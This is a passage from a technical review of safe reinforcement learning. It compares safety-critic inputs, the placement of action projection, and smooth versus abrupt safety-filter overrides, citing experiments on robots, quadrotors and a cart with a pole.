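A critic that takes both state and action as input has to learn about every kind of action the filter will check. A state-only critic avoids this, but the filter then needs a model to predict the state each action will produce. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) compared the two on a simulated four-legged robot. The critics estimated the probability that the robot would stay upright for a fixed number of steps. They learned from rollouts of the filtered task policy rather than a backup policy, so the experiment tests the choice of inputs but not whether training the critic separately helps.

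Training took place on flat ground, and the tests added uneven terrain, strong pushes and random disturbances to the robot's actions. Under pushes and on changed terrain, the state-action critic gave higher success rates and returns. The state-only version relied on the simulator's standard model of the robot, which no longer matched its motion. In one episode, that model predicted that the safety value would drop to about 0.5, but the state the robot reached had a value close to 1, so the filter made unnecessary corrections.

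With frequent action noise, the order reversed, and the state-only critic did better. Ju and colleagues attribute this to the state-action critic taking the action directly as input, which makes it more sensitive to large disturbances. The better choice therefore depends on whether the designer trusts the dynamics model or the coverage of actions more. Computing limits can also determine the choice. In Nakamura and colleagues' system, predicting the next state for more than 50 candidate actions exhausted the graphics card's memory, while a state-action critic could evaluate 7,600 in about 10 milliseconds.

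### Projection in the policy or in the environment

Training the task policy through a filter creates a separate learning problem. Suppose the filter requires the car to brake at 6.2 m/s² or more and replaces any weaker action with the closest permitted one, a method called action projection. Proposals of 0, 3 and 5 m/s² all become 6.2 and have the same outcome, so the reward doesn't indicate that 5 is closer to an acceptable action than 0. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing and examines how it affects two designs.

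If the projection is part of the environment, the reward critic evaluates the proposed action. An accurate critic gives all three proposals the same value, so its gradient is zero between them. If the projection is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only the executed action, and the algorithm differentiates through the projection. The projection's gradient is then zero, because a small change in the proposal does not change the executed action. With several action dimensions, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set disappears.

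Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value is the same whether the projection is placed in the environment or in the policy. For an algorithm such as A2C, which samples random actions and learns a critic over states, even the individual updates are identical. The two designs differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose deterministic policy follows an action critic's gradient. With the projection in the environment, the critic should be flat across actions that project to the same action, but a learned critic never is perfectly, so its errors add a spurious gradient that the policy follows. Placing the projection in the policy removes that part of the gradient exactly.

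The experiments with TD3 support this explanation. The environment design performed clearly better on quadrotor balancing, building energy management and obstacle avoidance. Several runs with the projection in the policy failed to converge on these tasks. The policy design was slightly better on a simple pendulum. All four tasks used safe sets computed or specified in advance, so errors in a learned safety critic did not affect the comparison.

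The usual remedy penalises the distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a squared penalty, the three braking proposals receive penalties of 38, 10 and 1.4, which gives the policy a clear direction for improvement. In the environment design, the penalty goes into the reward. In the policy design, it enters through either an extra loss on each action or a separate critic that predicts future penalties. The separate critic worked better in the two balancing tasks and in energy management, where safe actions were largely also high-reward actions. The extra loss worked better for steering, where the best path ran close to the obstacles.

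With the better of these two remedies, the policy design matched or outperformed the penalised environment design on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The environment design is therefore the easier starting point. However, its penalty changes the task by discouraging the agent from proposing actions that need correction, even where relying on the filter would earn the most reward. FAITH avoids this by training its task policy on reward alone, so the policy has to learn without the penalty's guidance.

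### Abrupt overrides and a diverging reward critic

Filters can also destabilise the reward critic. Cao, Zhao and colleagues tested this in June 2026 in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, using a cart that had to balance a pole. A fixed safety controller, designed from a model of the system, steered the cart toward position 0. The SAC task policy had to hold the cart at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m, and targets farther from 0 conflicted more with the safety controller. The filter switched fully to that controller whenever the safety margin became too small.

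With targets of 0.1 and 0.2 m, the frequency of interventions stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, the reward critic's loss rose sharply and the policy stopped improving. Cao and colleagues attribute this to persistent interventions, which make the critic extrapolate to actions the agent never executes. They add that aliasing hides differences between proposed actions, and that sudden switching makes the environment's response change abruptly near the safety boundary. The timing fits this account, but the experiment does not show how much each effect contributes.

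Their alternative, AutoSafe, blends the two actions:

executed action = (1 − w) × task action + w × safe action

The weight w is 0 when the state is clearly safe and rises to 1 at the safety boundary, where the safety controller takes over completely. A learned parameter p controls how late w rises. Halfway to the boundary, w is 0.38 if p = 1 and 0.08 if p = 5. Blending also reduces the task policy's random exploration near danger, and the actor can learn from gradients that pass through the blend.

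In the cart experiment, AutoSafe learned steadily with all three targets. The next table compares it with abrupt switching on four simulated tasks, with five runs each. Each cell gives the return and then the number of violations.

| Task | Abrupt switching | AutoSafe |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 384.5 / 0 | 477.7 / 0 |
| Blood glucose control | −124.0 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 |
| Quadrotor | 17.5 / 50.0 | 740.8 / 0 |
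| Four-legged robot | 1,880.5 / 0.2 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

The quadrotor result is by far the clearest. On glucose control, abrupt switching achieved slightly higher returns, and on the four-legged robot, returns varied too much between runs to establish a difference. AutoSafe changes both the smoothness of the override and the gradient available to the actor, so the comparison does not show which change matters more.

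Learning p lets reward influence the filter. As the cart's target moved farther from the safety controller's preferred position, p rose, and the filter intervened less at the same distance from danger. This helps when the safety controller is overcautious, and the full override at the boundary limits the risk. If a learned safety critic replaced the fixed controller's safety margin, an underestimate of danger could delay both the blending and the final override.
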